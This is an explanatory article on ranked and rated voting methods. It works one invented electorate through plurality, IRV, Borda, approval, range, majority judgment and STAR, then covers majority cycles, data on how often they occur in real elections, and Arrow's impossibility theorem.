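# Rated and ranked voting methods: majority cycles and strategic incentives

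## How do ranked and rated ballots choose a winner?

A voting method turns many people's opinions into one decision, such as the choice of a president or mayor. *Voting Procedures* (Brams and Fishburn, 2002), a survey of the field, defines a method by the ballots that voters may cast and the way of counting them to find a winner. With two candidates, the choice of method seldom matters, because most methods elect the one whom more voters prefer. It matters much more with three or more candidates, because sensible methods can then elect different people from the same voters with the same opinions.

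Most proposed alternatives to the ordinary one-name ballot are either ranked or rated. Ranked methods ask each voter to put the candidates in order. Rated methods, also called cardinal methods, ask each voter to give every candidate a score or grade from a fixed scale. Ranked methods are older. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, both members of the French Academy of Sciences, proposed rival versions in the late eighteenth century, and voters in Ireland, Malta and Australia rank candidates today. Most rated methods date from the 1970s or later. Their advocates hope to avoid a problem that Condorcet found in rankings, the majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Critics reply that voters can easily exaggerate a score, and some doubt that a public election should count strength of feeling at all.

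### What the ballots record

A one-name ballot records which candidate the voter chose to support. A ranked ballot adds the order of the others. With three candidates, a voter can choose from six strict orders, or thirteen if the rules allow ties. A ranking doesn't show how strongly the voter prefers one candidate to another. In *How to Choose a President, Mayor, Chair* (2021), de Swart imagines three voters who all prefer A to B. The first finds A good and B slightly less good, the second finds A excellent and B bad, and the third finds A bad and B even worse. Their ranked ballots are identical. In *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation* (2021), Rolland, Aubin and colleagues point out that a ranking also doesn't show whether the voter finds any of the candidates acceptable.

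A rated ballot records more than a ranked one if its scale has enough steps to separate the candidates a voter thinks unequal. The voter's ranking can then be worked out from the scores, but the scores can't be worked out from the ranking. Scores from 0 to 5, for example, allow 216 different ballots for three candidates. A short scale loses information that a ranking keeps. Approval voting has only two grades, so a ballot that approves both A and B doesn't show which one the voter prefers. Neither kind of ballot shows whether one voter's 4 means the same as another's.

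### One electorate

An invented electorate illustrates the differences. It has 100 voters in three groups, and each voter scores three candidates from 0 to 5.

| Voters | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 4 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 35 | 0 | 5 | 1 | B, C, A |
| 25 | 3 | 1 | 5 | C, A, B |

The largest group likes A best but thinks B almost as good. The second group likes only B. The third wants C but would accept A as a second choice. For now, we assume that everyone casts a sincere ballot, one that reports the voter's true ranking or ratings.

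### Methods that add numbers

In four of the best-known methods, each voter in effect writes a number beside each candidate's name, officials add up the numbers, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Smith (2000), in *Range voting*, describes these methods as a single class whose members differ only in the lists of numbers a voter may write.

Under plurality, the usual method in American and British elections, a voter gives one candidate a 1 and the rest a 0. A gets 40 votes, B 35 and C 25, so A wins, although 60 of the 100 voters preferred someone else.

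The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one point and a last place nothing. (With more candidates the top award rises, so that a candidate always earns one point for each rival ranked lower.) The totals are:

- A: 40 × 2 + 35 × 0 + 25 × 1 = 105
- B: 40 × 1 + 35 × 2 + 25 × 0 = 110
- C: 40 × 0 + 35 × 1 + 25 × 2 = 85

B wins narrowly. Eric Pacuit's encyclopedia entry *Voting Methods* shows that the same totals can be found by adding up the votes a candidate would receive in a head-to-head contest with each rival. B would get 35 votes against A and 75 against C, for a total of 110. The Borda count therefore reflects the size of every head-to-head win and loss, but it treats each step down a ballot as equal. The 40 voters in the first group rated B only one point below A and four points above C, but their Borda points place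 B exactly halfway between A and C.

Under approval voting, voters may vote for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. With three candidates, a voter can cast eight different ballots. Brams and Fishburn pointed out in *Approval Voting* (1978) that approving everyone has the same effect as approving no one, so the eight ballots have only seven distinct effects.

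To turn scores into approvals, a voter has to choose a cutoff. If everyone approves the candidates they score at 3 or more, the first group approves A and B, the second approves B alone, and the third approves C and A. B wins with 75 approvals to A's 65 and C's 25. Other cutoffs are just as sincere. By the usual definition, an approval ballot is sincere if, for each candidate it approves, it also approves everyone the voter prefers to that candidate. A voter with a strict ranking of three can therefore sincerely approve the top one or the top two. If everyone here approved only their favourite, A would win, as under plurality. In *Approval Voting*, a retrospective, Weber, one of the method's inventors, offers a rule for voters who know nothing about how others will vote: approve every candidate who is better than the average of the field. The first group's average is 3, so they approve A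 and B. The second group's is 2, so they approve B alone. The third group's average is also 3, which equals their score for A, so the rule leaves them free to approve A or not. B wins with 75 approvals either way.

Range voting, also known as score voting, drops the line and adds the scores themselves.

- A: 40 × 5 + 35 × 0 + 25 × 3 = 275
- B: 40 × 4 + 35 × 5 + 25 × 1 = 360
- C: 40 × 0 + 35 × 1 + 25 × 5 = 160

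Under range voting, B beats A by 85 points. Sixty-five voters mildly prefer A to B, 40 of them by one point and 25 by two, which gives A a 90-point lead among them. The other 35 prefer B by the full five points, which gives B a 175-point lead among them. Smith's version uses a scale from −1 to +1 instead of 0 to 5, but stretching or shifting the scale in the same way for every voter never changes the winner.

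### Methods that end in a runoff

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) counts ranked ballots in rounds. In each round, a ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. If nobody has a majority, officials remove the candidate with the fewest votes, transfer those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each, and count again. The idea dates back to the nineteenth-century English reformer Thomas Hare. Australians call it the alternative vote.

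In the first round, A has 40 votes, B has 35 and C has 25, so C is eliminated. All 25 of C's supporters rank A second, so A wins the next round 65 to 35. With three candidates, eliminating the last leaves the top two, so an election with two separate rounds of voting would have the same result if nobody changed their mind.

The count used the second choices of C's supporters. The 40 voters who ranked A first never needed a second choice, so their near-equal liking for B did not affect the result. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, object to this feature of IRV because of how it treats candidates with broad support but few first places, and voters whose favourite loses only in the final round, when it is too late for their next choice to count.

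STAR ("score then automatic runoff"), the method that Wolk and her co-authors favour, also ends in a runoff but chooses the finalists by score. Voters score every candidate from 0 to 5. Officials add up the scores, as in range voting, and the two candidates with the highest totals become finalists. Each ballot then counts as one full vote for whichever finalist it scores higher, or as no preference if it scores them equally.

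Here B (360) and A (275) reach the runoff ahead of C (160). A wins because more voters score A above B than the reverse, by 65 to 35. The size of the gap between scores affects only the first step, so in the runoff a voter who puts A one point above B has the same weight as a voter who puts B five points above A. STAR is therefore a hybrid that uses a rated ballot but ends with an ordinary majority vote between two candidates.

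### Majority judgment

In majority judgment, voters give each candidate a verbal grade, for example Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor or Reject. Its inventors, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, wanted voters to judge candidates in words that people already share. In *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, Balinski and Laraki (2017) then consider what a majority of voters thinks of each candidate separately, without adding scores or holding a runoff.

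Officials sort each candidate's grades from best to worst, and the middle grade is the candidate's majority-grade. Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, defines it as the highest grade that an absolute majority approves, meaning that more than half the voters gave the candidate that grade or a better one. The candidate with the highest majority-grade wins.

If we treat the scores from 0 to 5 as six grades, B's majority-grade is 4, because 75 voters give B 4 or more but only 35 give it 5. A's is 3, because 65 give it 3 or more but only 40 give it more than 3. C's is 1, because 60 give it 1 or more but only 25 give it more than 1. B wins because it has the highest majority-grade.

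When there are few grades and many candidates, two candidates will often share a majority-grade and need a tie-break. In a large electorate, the tie-break compares the share of voters who graded each tied candidate above the shared majority-grade and the share who graded each below it. If the largest of these four shares is for grades above the majority-grade, the candidate who received them ranks ahead of the other. If it is for grades below, that candidate ranks behind.

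Balinski and Laraki give an example from a poll taken just before the 2012 French presidential election, using 737 ballots chosen to match the official first-round result. François Hollande, the Socialist, and François Bayrou, a centrist, both had a majority-grade of Good.

| | Above Good | Below Good |
|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 45.05% | 43.28% |
| Bayrou | 34.06% | 40.71% |

Hollande ranks first because the 45.05% of voters who rated him better than Good is the largest of the four figures. Bayrou ranks second, although he came only fifth, with 9.1%, on the same voters' one-name ballots.

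Small juries need a finer rule, because with six or seven judges the four shares can easily be equal. The full version compares wider and wider blocks of grades around the middle of the two lists until the blocks differ. The candidate with the better block then ranks higher. If neither block is better throughout, the candidate whose grades are closer together ranks higher.

Writers usually class majority judgment as a cardinal method because voters grade each candidate separately. But the count uses only the order of the grades and never adds or averages them, so voters must agree that Good is better than Fair without having to decide how much better.

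### Seven results from one set of opinions

| Method | Ballot | Deciding figures | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | One name | A 40, B 35, C 25 | A |
| IRV | Ranked | A 65, B 35, after C goes out | A |
| Borda count | Ranked | B 110, A 105, C 85 | B |
| Approval voting (scores of 3 or more) | Rated | B 75, A 65, C 25 | B |
| Range voting | Rated | B 360, A 275, C 160 | B |
| Majority judgment | Rated | B 4, A 3, C 1 | B |
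| STAR | Rated | A 65, B 35, in the runoff | A |

The type of ballot alone does not determine the winner. The Borda count, a ranked method, elects B, while STAR, which uses a rated ballot, elects A. IRV also elects A, because both IRV and STAR end by putting A against B, and A wins 65 to 35. Neither method puts A against C, who would win 60 to 40. Majority preferences in this electorate form a cycle, so no candidate beats both rivals. Condorcet methods, which are designed to elect a candidate who does, therefore need a further rule to choose a winner.

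Changing one group's score for a candidate affects the rated methods differently. Suppose the 40 voters in the first group think less of B and give B a 3, 2 or 1 instead of a 4. They still rank the candidates A, B, C, so nothing changes under plurality, IRV or the Borda count. STAR still elects A because A and B remain the two finalists. The outcome does change under the other three methods, but at different scores for B.

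| First group's score for B | Range voting | Approval (3 or more) | Majority judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B, 360 to 275 | B, 75 to 65 | B, grade 4 to 3 |
| 3 | B, 320 to 275 | B, 75 to 65 | A, on the tie-break |
| 2 | B, 280 to 275 | A, 65 to 35 | A, grade 3 to 2 |
| 1 | A, 275 to 240 | A, 65 to 35 | A, grade 3 to 1 |

In the second row, A and B tie with a majority-grade of 3, so the tie-break applies. 40 voters grade A above 3 and 35 grade A below it, while 35 grade B above 3 and 25 grade B below it. The largest of these four numbers is the 40 who grade A above 3, so A wins, although B leads by 45 points under range voting.

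The third row shows how much the choice of numbers can matter when a method adds them. Balinski and Laraki report that Danish schools use six grades worth 12, 10, 7, 4, 2 and 0 points. If those values replace 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 and every voter's grades stay the same, B's lead of 280 to 275 becomes a defeat by 630 to 655. The majority judgment result does not change, because it is unaffected by any relabelling that keeps the grades in order.

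### Where the rated methods came from

The Center for Election Science, an American advocacy group, traces approval voting to the papal election of 1294. After that election, the cardinals could vote for any number of candidates, and they had elected forty-one popes this way by 1621.

Brams (1993), in *Approval Voting and the Good Society*, says that several analysts independently arrived at the modern version of approval voting in the 1970s. One was Robert Weber, who named it in 1977. Weber writes that two elections in New York State prompted his proposal. He was a graduate student at Cornell University, in Ithaca, and had backed losing candidates in both. In 1970 two candidates split the liberal vote for a US Senate seat, and the Conservative, James Buckley, won with 39 percent. The next year the Democrat won the Ithaca mayoralty with 29.1 percent, just ahead of the official Republican,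 while two independent Republicans took 31.8 percent between them.

Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University, and Peter Fishburn, then at Pennsylvania State University, gave the method its first full analysis in their 1978 article. They too used the 1970 Senate race, in which Charles Goodell came last of the three candidates with 24 percent. They cited an estimate that he would have won under approval voting with about 59 percent, against about 55 percent for each of the others. The estimate deserves some caution because voters never saw an approval ballot. *Approval Voting in Scientific and Engineering Societies* (Brams and Fishburn, 1992) lists four societies that adopted the method for society-wide elections in 1987 and 1988. The largest was the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with about 300,000 members.

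Judges in sports such as diving added up marks long before anyone proposed doing so in public elections. The usual source for range voting as an electoral method is Warren Smith's December 2000 paper. Smith argued that, among methods that work by addition, range voting gives voters the most freedom and the strongest incentive to report their opinion of every candidate. He supported this argument with a computer comparison of 31 methods.

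Balinski and Laraki introduced majority judgment in 2007 and published a book on it a few years later. Laraki recalls that they learned from figure skating, wine tasting and piano competitions, where judges grade each entrant instead of ranking the field. Sports officials had already found that a single judge could pull an average up or down, and some had begun to discard the extreme marks. Diving competitions with seven judges drop the two highest and two lowest marks and add the other three. Majority judgment extends this trimming, keeping only as many of the middle grades as are needed to separate two candidates.

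STAR is the most recent of these methods. Wolk and colleagues date it to 2014 and explain that early simulations favoured a scale of 0 to 5 because shorter scales gave less representative winners and longer ones were only slightly better. Jameson Quinn, one of the three authors, ran the early simulations and had expected them to favour methods like majority judgment.

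## Where do majority cycles come from, and how do ranked rules handle them?

In the electorate of 100 voters, A beats B by 65 votes to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival head to head. The term comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the problem in 1785.

Every voter here has a consistent ranking. The cycle arises because the three majorities consist of different people.

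| Majority | Who belongs to it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | The 40 and the 25 | 65 |
| B over C | The 40 and the 35 | 75 |
| C over A | The 35 and the 25 | 60 |

Any two of these majorities share a group, but nobody belongs to all three, because no ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Since each voter belongs to at most two of the majorities, their sizes add up to at most twice the electorate, which is 200 here. So at least one majority in any three-way cycle contains at most two-thirds of the voters. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, gives the smallest example, in which three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, and each majority is two to one, exactly at the limit.

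### Preferences that prevent cycles

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described a kind of electorate in which cycles can't happen. The candidates can be placed on a line, for instance from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are in either direction from the voter's favourite point. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

With three candidates, L on the left, M in the middle and R on the right, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks M last. If a majority prefers L to M, those voters must therefore all rank L first, M second and R third. The same majority prefers L to R, so R can't complete a cycle by beating L. The same argument applies with left and right swapped.

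The 100 voters don't fit on any such line. A is the last choice of 35 of them, B of 25 and C of 40, so whichever candidate we put in the middle, some voters rank that candidate last.

Real electorates never satisfy the condition exactly either. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, point out that almost every possible ranking turns up in a large sample of voters. They argue that approximate single-peakedness is usually enough, as long as relatively few voters rank the middle candidate last. Their closest case is a 2017 survey of 938 Dutch voters, in which the centre-left party D66 led the conservative VVD by 15 respondents, and the VVD led the left-wing GroenLinks by 8. Despite these small margins, a slightly different sample would probably not have reversed both results and made a cycle. The only ranking that helps to reverse both is GroenLinks, VVD,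 D66, which puts the middle party last, and only 50 respondents held it. A new sample would need many more of these voters without gaining others who cancel them out.

A single line is a strong assumption, since voters may judge candidates on several unrelated issues. In that case, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed only if voters' ideal positions balance exactly around a central point. Richard McKelvey showed in 1979 that without this balance, a cycle can extend across every possible policy. Tideman (2023) is less worried about cycles in elections. In *Choosing among the Variety of proposed Voting Reforms*, he reports that real rankings closely fit a model in which voters' positions form a bell curve in two or more dimensions and voters prefer the nearest candidate. In this model, the candidate nearest the centre of the curve beats all the others, apart from random error. Elections also offer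 only a few candidates, while McKelvey's cycles can pass through any policy.

### Three ways to break the cycle

Minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method, three of the best-known Condorcet methods, settle a cycle by comparing the sizes of the majorities. In one such cycle, C beats A by 20 votes, A beats B by 30, and B beats C by 50.

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. A's worst defeat is by 20 votes, B's is by 30 and C's is by 50, so A wins.

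Under ranked pairs, which Tideman published in 1987, officials go through the majorities from largest to smallest and accept each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. Here they accept B over C first (75 votes) and then A over B (65). Together these place A above C, so officials reject the 60-vote majority for C over A, and the final order is A, B, C.

The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, which are chains where each candidate beats the next. A chain is as strong as its weakest win. Suppose A beats B with 65 votes, B beats C with 75, and C beats A with 60. A's win over B has strength 65, while B's chain to A through C has strength 60, so A is ahead of B. A's chain to C through B has strength 65, while C's win over A has strength 60, so A is also ahead of C and wins.

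In a cycle of three, all three methods have the same effect as reversing the smallest majority and electing whoever then beats both rivals. Tideman defends this on the grounds that one of the three contests in a real cycle is often within a vote or two of going the other way, so its result may depend on who happened to vote. That defence doesn't help much with our electorate, where the smallest majority is 60 to 40. A better argument here is that electing A leaves the smallest majority with a complaint. If A wins, 60 voters would have preferred C, whereas 65 would have preferred A if B had won, and 75 would have preferred B if C had won.

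With more candidates, the three methods can disagree. Add a fourth candidate, D, whom 49 of the 100 voters rank first and 51 rank last. D loses to each of A, B and C by 51 to 49. Because these defeats are so narrow, minimax elects D, the last choice of a majority, while ranked pairs and Schulze still elect A. *p-orderings* (2025), a mathematical study of ranking methods, notes that ranked pairs always puts a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest at the bottom. Tideman's remedy is to restrict minimax to the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside it. Here the Smith set is A, B and C, and A wins again. Darlington thinks such examples are no reason to reject minimax, and values it partly because ordinary voters can understand it. The operator of the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free polling site, was persuaded by his arguments and replaced Schulze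 with minimax as the default in 2017.

Most other Condorcet methods also elect A. Tideman lists four more that reverse the smallest majority in a cycle of three. Condorcet-Hare methods remove C, who has the fewest first places, and then elect A over B. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, describes two methods that give other results. Black's rule falls back on the Borda count and elects B, and Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins, gives a three-way tie.

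### Ranked methods that pass over the cycle

IRV and the Borda count need no special rule for cycles, because neither method checks for them. IRV elects A without comparing A with C, so the count doesn't show that a majority prefers C to A. The Borda count gives each candidate a single total, and totals can always be ranked. It elects B, although 65 voters prefer A to B.

In a majority cycle, whoever wins, a majority prefers some other candidate. No method can avoid this, because it comes from the voters' preferences. The result can also depend on a candidate who loses. A wins under IRV, but if B withdrew, C would beat A by 60 to 40. Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows that ranked methods in general face this kind of problem.

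### How often should cycles occur?

Theorists first estimated the frequency of cycles with a model called impartial culture, in which each voter picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. With three candidates, the chance of a cycle approaches about 8.8 percent as the electorate grows, and it is higher with more candidates. A larger electorate doesn't eliminate cycles because every head-to-head contest in the model is a tie on average, so chance decides the results however many people vote.

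A small change to the model gives a very different answer. In 1967 Williamson and Sargent proposed what Durand calls perturbed culture, in which each voter adopts one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. If the favoured ranking places A above B, the expected share of voters who prefer A to B is θ + (1 − θ)/2, which is more than half whenever θ is above zero. If θ is 0.02, A's expected share is 51 percent. Among 10,000 voters, that is an expected lead of 200 votes, with typical random variation of about 100. Among a million voters, the expected lead is 20,000 and the variation about 1,000. As the electorate grows, the chance of a cycle falls to zero because every majority comes to agree with the favoured ranking.

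Durand considers both models unrealistic but finds that perturbed culture fits real elections better on this point. But perturbed culture assumes that the electorate leans towards a single ranking. If a million voters were drawn from a population with the same proportions as our 100, a cycle would be almost certain. A large electorate makes accidental cycles unlikely, but it doesn't prevent cycles that reflect a real three-way division of opinion.

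### How often do they occur?

Researchers can check for cycles using full records of ranked ballots, or surveys from which they can work out rankings. Song's *What difference does a voting rule make?* (2023) examines 115 American IRV elections and 1,022 surveys from the Politbarometer, a long-running German opinion poll. Graham-Squire and McCune's *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) covers 182 American elections in which nobody had a majority of first places. This excludes elections where such a majority guarantees a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić's *BallotRank* (2026) has the largest collection, and Barbaro and Kurella used national surveys from 59 countries. Some of the American elections appear in more than one set.

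| Elections or polls | Counted by | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, IRV | Song | 115 | 0 |
| German surveys | Song | 1,022 | 1 |
| American, no first-round majority | Graham-Squire and McCune | 182 | 1 |
| American, all types | Todd and Volić | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish councils | Todd and Volić | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian, state and local | Todd and Volić | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | Todd and Volić | 22,309 | 5,884 |
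| National election surveys | Barbaro and Kurella | 253 | 1 |

The online polls stand out because about 26 percent of them have no Condorcet winner. Most are very small, so two options can easily tie, and a tie can also prevent a Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a collection that includes sports results and city rankings. In 86 percent of cases one candidate beat all the others, and in another 8 percent the best candidate was unbeaten but tied with at least one other. In the remaining 6 percent or so, every candidate lost to at least one other.

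Majority cycles occur in about 1 percent of public elections or fewer. The one cycle found among the 253 national surveys, in the Peruvian presidential election of 2011, is doubtful. When Barbaro and Kurella weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups, the cycle disappeared, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 percent of their resampled elections.

Todd and Volić also applied minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze to the 16 American and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner. Apart from ties, the three methods always agreed. Todd and Volić's own method, which adapts Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, chose the same winner in only six of the 16.

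### Two American cycles

The first documented cycle in an American political election was in the 2021 race for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, worked out the head-to-head results for the three leading candidates. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon 4,324 to 4,098, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beat Arab 4,056 to 4,037. IRV eliminated Gordon and elected Worlobah. The Borda count would have elected Arab.

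The Condorcet methods can elect either Arab or Worlobah, depending on how the size of a majority is measured. Worlobah's win over Arab has the smallest margin, 19 votes, and reversing it elects Arab. But Gordon's win over Worlobah has the fewest supporters, 3,708, and reversing it elects Worlobah. Todd and Volić report Worlobah as the winner under minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze, which is consistent with measuring majorities by number of supporters. Darlington prefers margins and warns that the two measures can disagree when voters leave candidates unranked. The measures can't disagree in our electorate, because every voter ranks every candidate.

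The second cycle occurred a year later in a school board election in Oakland, California. In *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, McCune (2023) found that Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322. Manigo's win is the smallest by both margin and votes for the winner, so minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze elect Hutchinson, as IRV did. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) applied five versions of the Borda count to the same ballots, and four of them elected Resnick.

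Both cycles might disappear if we knew more of the voters' preferences. In Oakland, 3,740 people ranked only Resnick, so their ballots don't show whether they preferred Manigo or Hutchinson, whose contest was decided by 48 votes. A slight preference for Hutchinson among them would have made him the Condorcet winner. In Minneapolis, 822 ballots ranked Gordon but neither Arab nor Worlobah, whose contest was decided by 19 votes. Some of those voters may have left both off because the city let them rank only three of the five candidates, and McCune suggests that full rankings might have removed the cycle.

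Missing preferences can hide a cycle as well as create one. In 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, the rules prevented voters from ranking every candidate. Researchers usually treat unranked candidates as tied for last place, so a majority that would have completed a cycle may be missing from the data.

### What rarity does to the argument

Advocates of rated methods often present cycles as a basic defect of ranked voting. Laraki argues that observers have seldom seen one partly because few elections collect rankings, and fewer still publish the details needed to check. This argument was reasonable when data were scarce, but it is much weaker now that researchers have examined nearly 2,000 public elections. Laraki accepts that Song's figures suggest cycles are rare, and argues instead that majority judgment never needs a special procedure to resolve one. Tideman concludes from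 the same figures that choosing a cycle-breaking rule matters little more than choosing a tie-breaking rule for plurality.

Tideman's conclusion seems right for large public elections with a few serious candidates. Lawmakers who adopt a Condorcet method still have to specify what happens in a cycle, and even a rare cycle can affect who wins an important office. But avoiding cycles is too small a practical benefit to justify, by itself, a change from ranked to rated ballots. The two kinds of method can also elect different candidates when there is a Condorcet winner, and elections with a Condorcet winner are far more common than cycles.

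The counts cover only the candidates who ran, or whom a survey asked about, and more ballots of the same kind won't fix that. A politician who would have completed a cycle may have stayed out to avoid splitting the vote, or a party may have blocked the nomination. Voters who misreport their rankings can also hide a real cycle or produce a false one. Tideman notes that nobody has measured how the choice of voting method affects who stands, what positions candidates take or how many people vote strategically.

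Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly about parties and candidates, but they also have gaps. Barbaro and Kurella identify only two national elections in which earlier research found a likely cycle, the Danish election of 1994 and the American presidential election of 2016. Their own data begin in 1996, too late for the Danish case, and they had to leave out several American presidential elections because the survey asked respondents to rate only two candidates.

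## Why do rated methods never produce a cycle, and does this escape Arrow's theorem?

In our electorate, range voting ranks B first, A second and C third. The voters' preferences still contain a majority cycle, but range voting gives each candidate a total based only on that candidate's own scores, without comparing candidates in pairs. These totals can't form a cycle, because if B's total is higher than A's, and A's is higher than C's, then B's must be higher than C's. Candidates can still tie.

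The same reasoning applies to the number of approvals under approval voting. The absence of cycles is less obvious in majority judgment, where the tie-break compares two candidates at a time, but Balinski and Laraki describe a clearer equivalent procedure in *Judge : Don't Vote!*. Officials write down a candidate's middle grade, taking the lower one when there are two, then remove it and repeat with the remaining grades until none are left. They compare the resulting sequences for two candidates as they would alphabetize two words, by the first place where they differ, so the comparisons can't form a cycle.

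STAR is an exception among methods that use rated ballots, because its runoff compares two finalists head to head. In our electorate, it elects A. If B withdrew, A and C would be the finalists and C would win by 60 to 40, even if nobody changed a score.

A rated count doesn't even show whether there is a cycle. Suppose 25 of the 40 voters in the first group swap their scores for B with the 25 voters in the third group, so that the first 25 give B a 1 and the other 25 give B a 4. B still has thirty-five 5s, forty 4s and twenty-five 1s, so range voting, approval voting and majority judgment all give the same results as before. But 60 voters now prefer B to A, and 75 still prefer B to C, so B is the Condorcet winner and there is no longer a cycle.

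### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about methods that turn voters' rankings into a collective ranking. If there are at least two voters and three candidates, no such method can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: voters may submit any rankings.
- Ordering: the result is always a complete ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
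- Unanimity: if every voter ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single voter whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.

Majority votes on every pair fail the ordering condition because the results can form a cycle. The Borda count always gives an ordering but fails independence. In our electorate, B beats A by 110 points to 105. If 10 of the 40 voters in the first group moved C from last place to second, no voter's order of A and B would change, but B's total would fall to 100, C's would rise to 95, and A would win with 105.

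Arrow's version of independence keeps the list of candidates fixed and compares different sets of ballots. Balinski and Laraki use a stronger version, in which the list can vary. If a candidate joins or leaves and voters' opinions of the others stay the same, the others must stay in the same order.

The scoring of the men's event at the 1997 European Figure Skating Championships violated this stronger condition. Officials converted each judge's marks into a ranking and then combined the rankings. Before Vlascenko skated, Urmanov was first, Zagorodniuk second and Candeloro third. Vlascenko finished sixth, but his performance moved Candeloro up to second and Zagorodniuk down to third. Balinski and Laraki report that the outcry led the sport to change its rules.

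### A short proof, and what changes with grades

Balinski and Laraki give a short proof of a theorem that is weaker than Arrow's because it assumes more. They require a method to treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. If A is tied with or ahead of B, and a voter changes their ballot in A's favour, the method must then put A ahead of B. They also use the stronger version of independence.

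Independence requires A and B to finish in the same order as they would if nobody else stood, so we can consider each pair separately. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with only two candidates, majority rule is the only method that meets the other conditions.

We can illustrate May's argument with our 65 voters who prefer A and 35 who prefer B. Suppose 30 of the 65 were indifferent, leaving 35 voters on each side. If the method put A ahead, swapping the candidates' names would have to put B ahead. But there would still be 35 voters on each side, and only the numbers matter when all voters count alike, so the result must be a tie. If the 30 then return to preferring A one at a time, the first breaks the tie in A's favour and the others keep A ahead, so A must beat B.

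The same argument puts B ahead of C and C ahead of A. The result is a cycle, so no method can meet all the conditions.

Balinski and Laraki then replace rankings with grades and keep every other condition. Infinitely many methods now satisfy the conditions, including majority judgment and any method that assigns points to the grades, with more points for better grades, and adds them up. May's argument no longer works because two voters with opposite preferences don't necessarily cancel out. One may give A a 5 and B a 4, while the other gives A a 0 and B a 5. Exchanging the candidates' names produces a different set of ballots, so the method doesn't have to declare a tie.

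The conditions restrict how a method can use the grades. Suppose Ann grades one candidate Good and another Poor, Bob does the reverse, and every other voter grades the two equally. Swapping Ann's and Bob's ballots can't change the result, because all voters count alike. But the swap also exchanges the two candidates' grades, which should reverse their order, so the candidates must tie. By repeating such swaps, Balinski and Laraki prove that a method meeting their conditions can use only the number of each grade that a candidate receives, not who prefers whom.

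The method therefore can't always follow the majority, even with two candidates. In Balinski and Laraki's example, two candidates' grades are consistent with a 65 percent majority for one or a 60 percent majority for the other, depending on which voters gave which grades. Any method that meets the conditions must give the same result in both cases.

Ranked methods can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Single-peaked preferences avoid it by limiting the rankings that voters can hold. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls Arrow's independence condition unjustifiably strong and argues that the impossibility disappears under a modified version. An advocate of ranked methods can therefore accept the theorem but reject one of its conditions.

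### Why scores alone are not enough

Ratings contain more information than rankings, but that alone doesn't let them escape Arrow's theorem. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved this using utilities, numbers that represent how well off or satisfied each person would be under each alternative. Even if the gaps between one person's utilities measure how strongly that person prefers one alternative to another, Arrow's impossibility remains unless we can compare utilities between people.

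Each voter may score on a private scale, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different zeros and different-sized degrees. If so, we can multiply all of one voter's scores by a positive number, or add the same number to each, without changing what they mean. If doing this changed the collective ranking, the ranking would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The first group gives A a 5 and B a 4. Multiplying both scores by 5 and subtracting 20 turns them into 5 and 0. The third group gives A a 3 and B a 1, and multiplying by 2.5 and subtracting 2.5 also gives 5 and 0. We can rescale any two unequal scores this way into any other two in the same order. If voters' scales aren't comparable, we can learn from their scores for A and B only which candidate each voter prefers, and rankings would give us the same information.

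Scores on private scales also show how large one gap is relative to another. For the first group, the gap between B and C is four times the gap between A and B, however we change the scale. But using this ratio to decide between A and B would mean taking account of C, which would violate independence.

Rated methods escape the theorem by comparing one voter's ratings with another's. Range voting gives a one-point gap the same weight whichever voter reports it. Majority judgment ignores the size of the gaps and requires only that one voter's "Good" mean the same as another's.

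Arrow rejected such comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Balinski and Laraki instead conclude from his theorem that voters need a common language of grades, which they think their method supplies.

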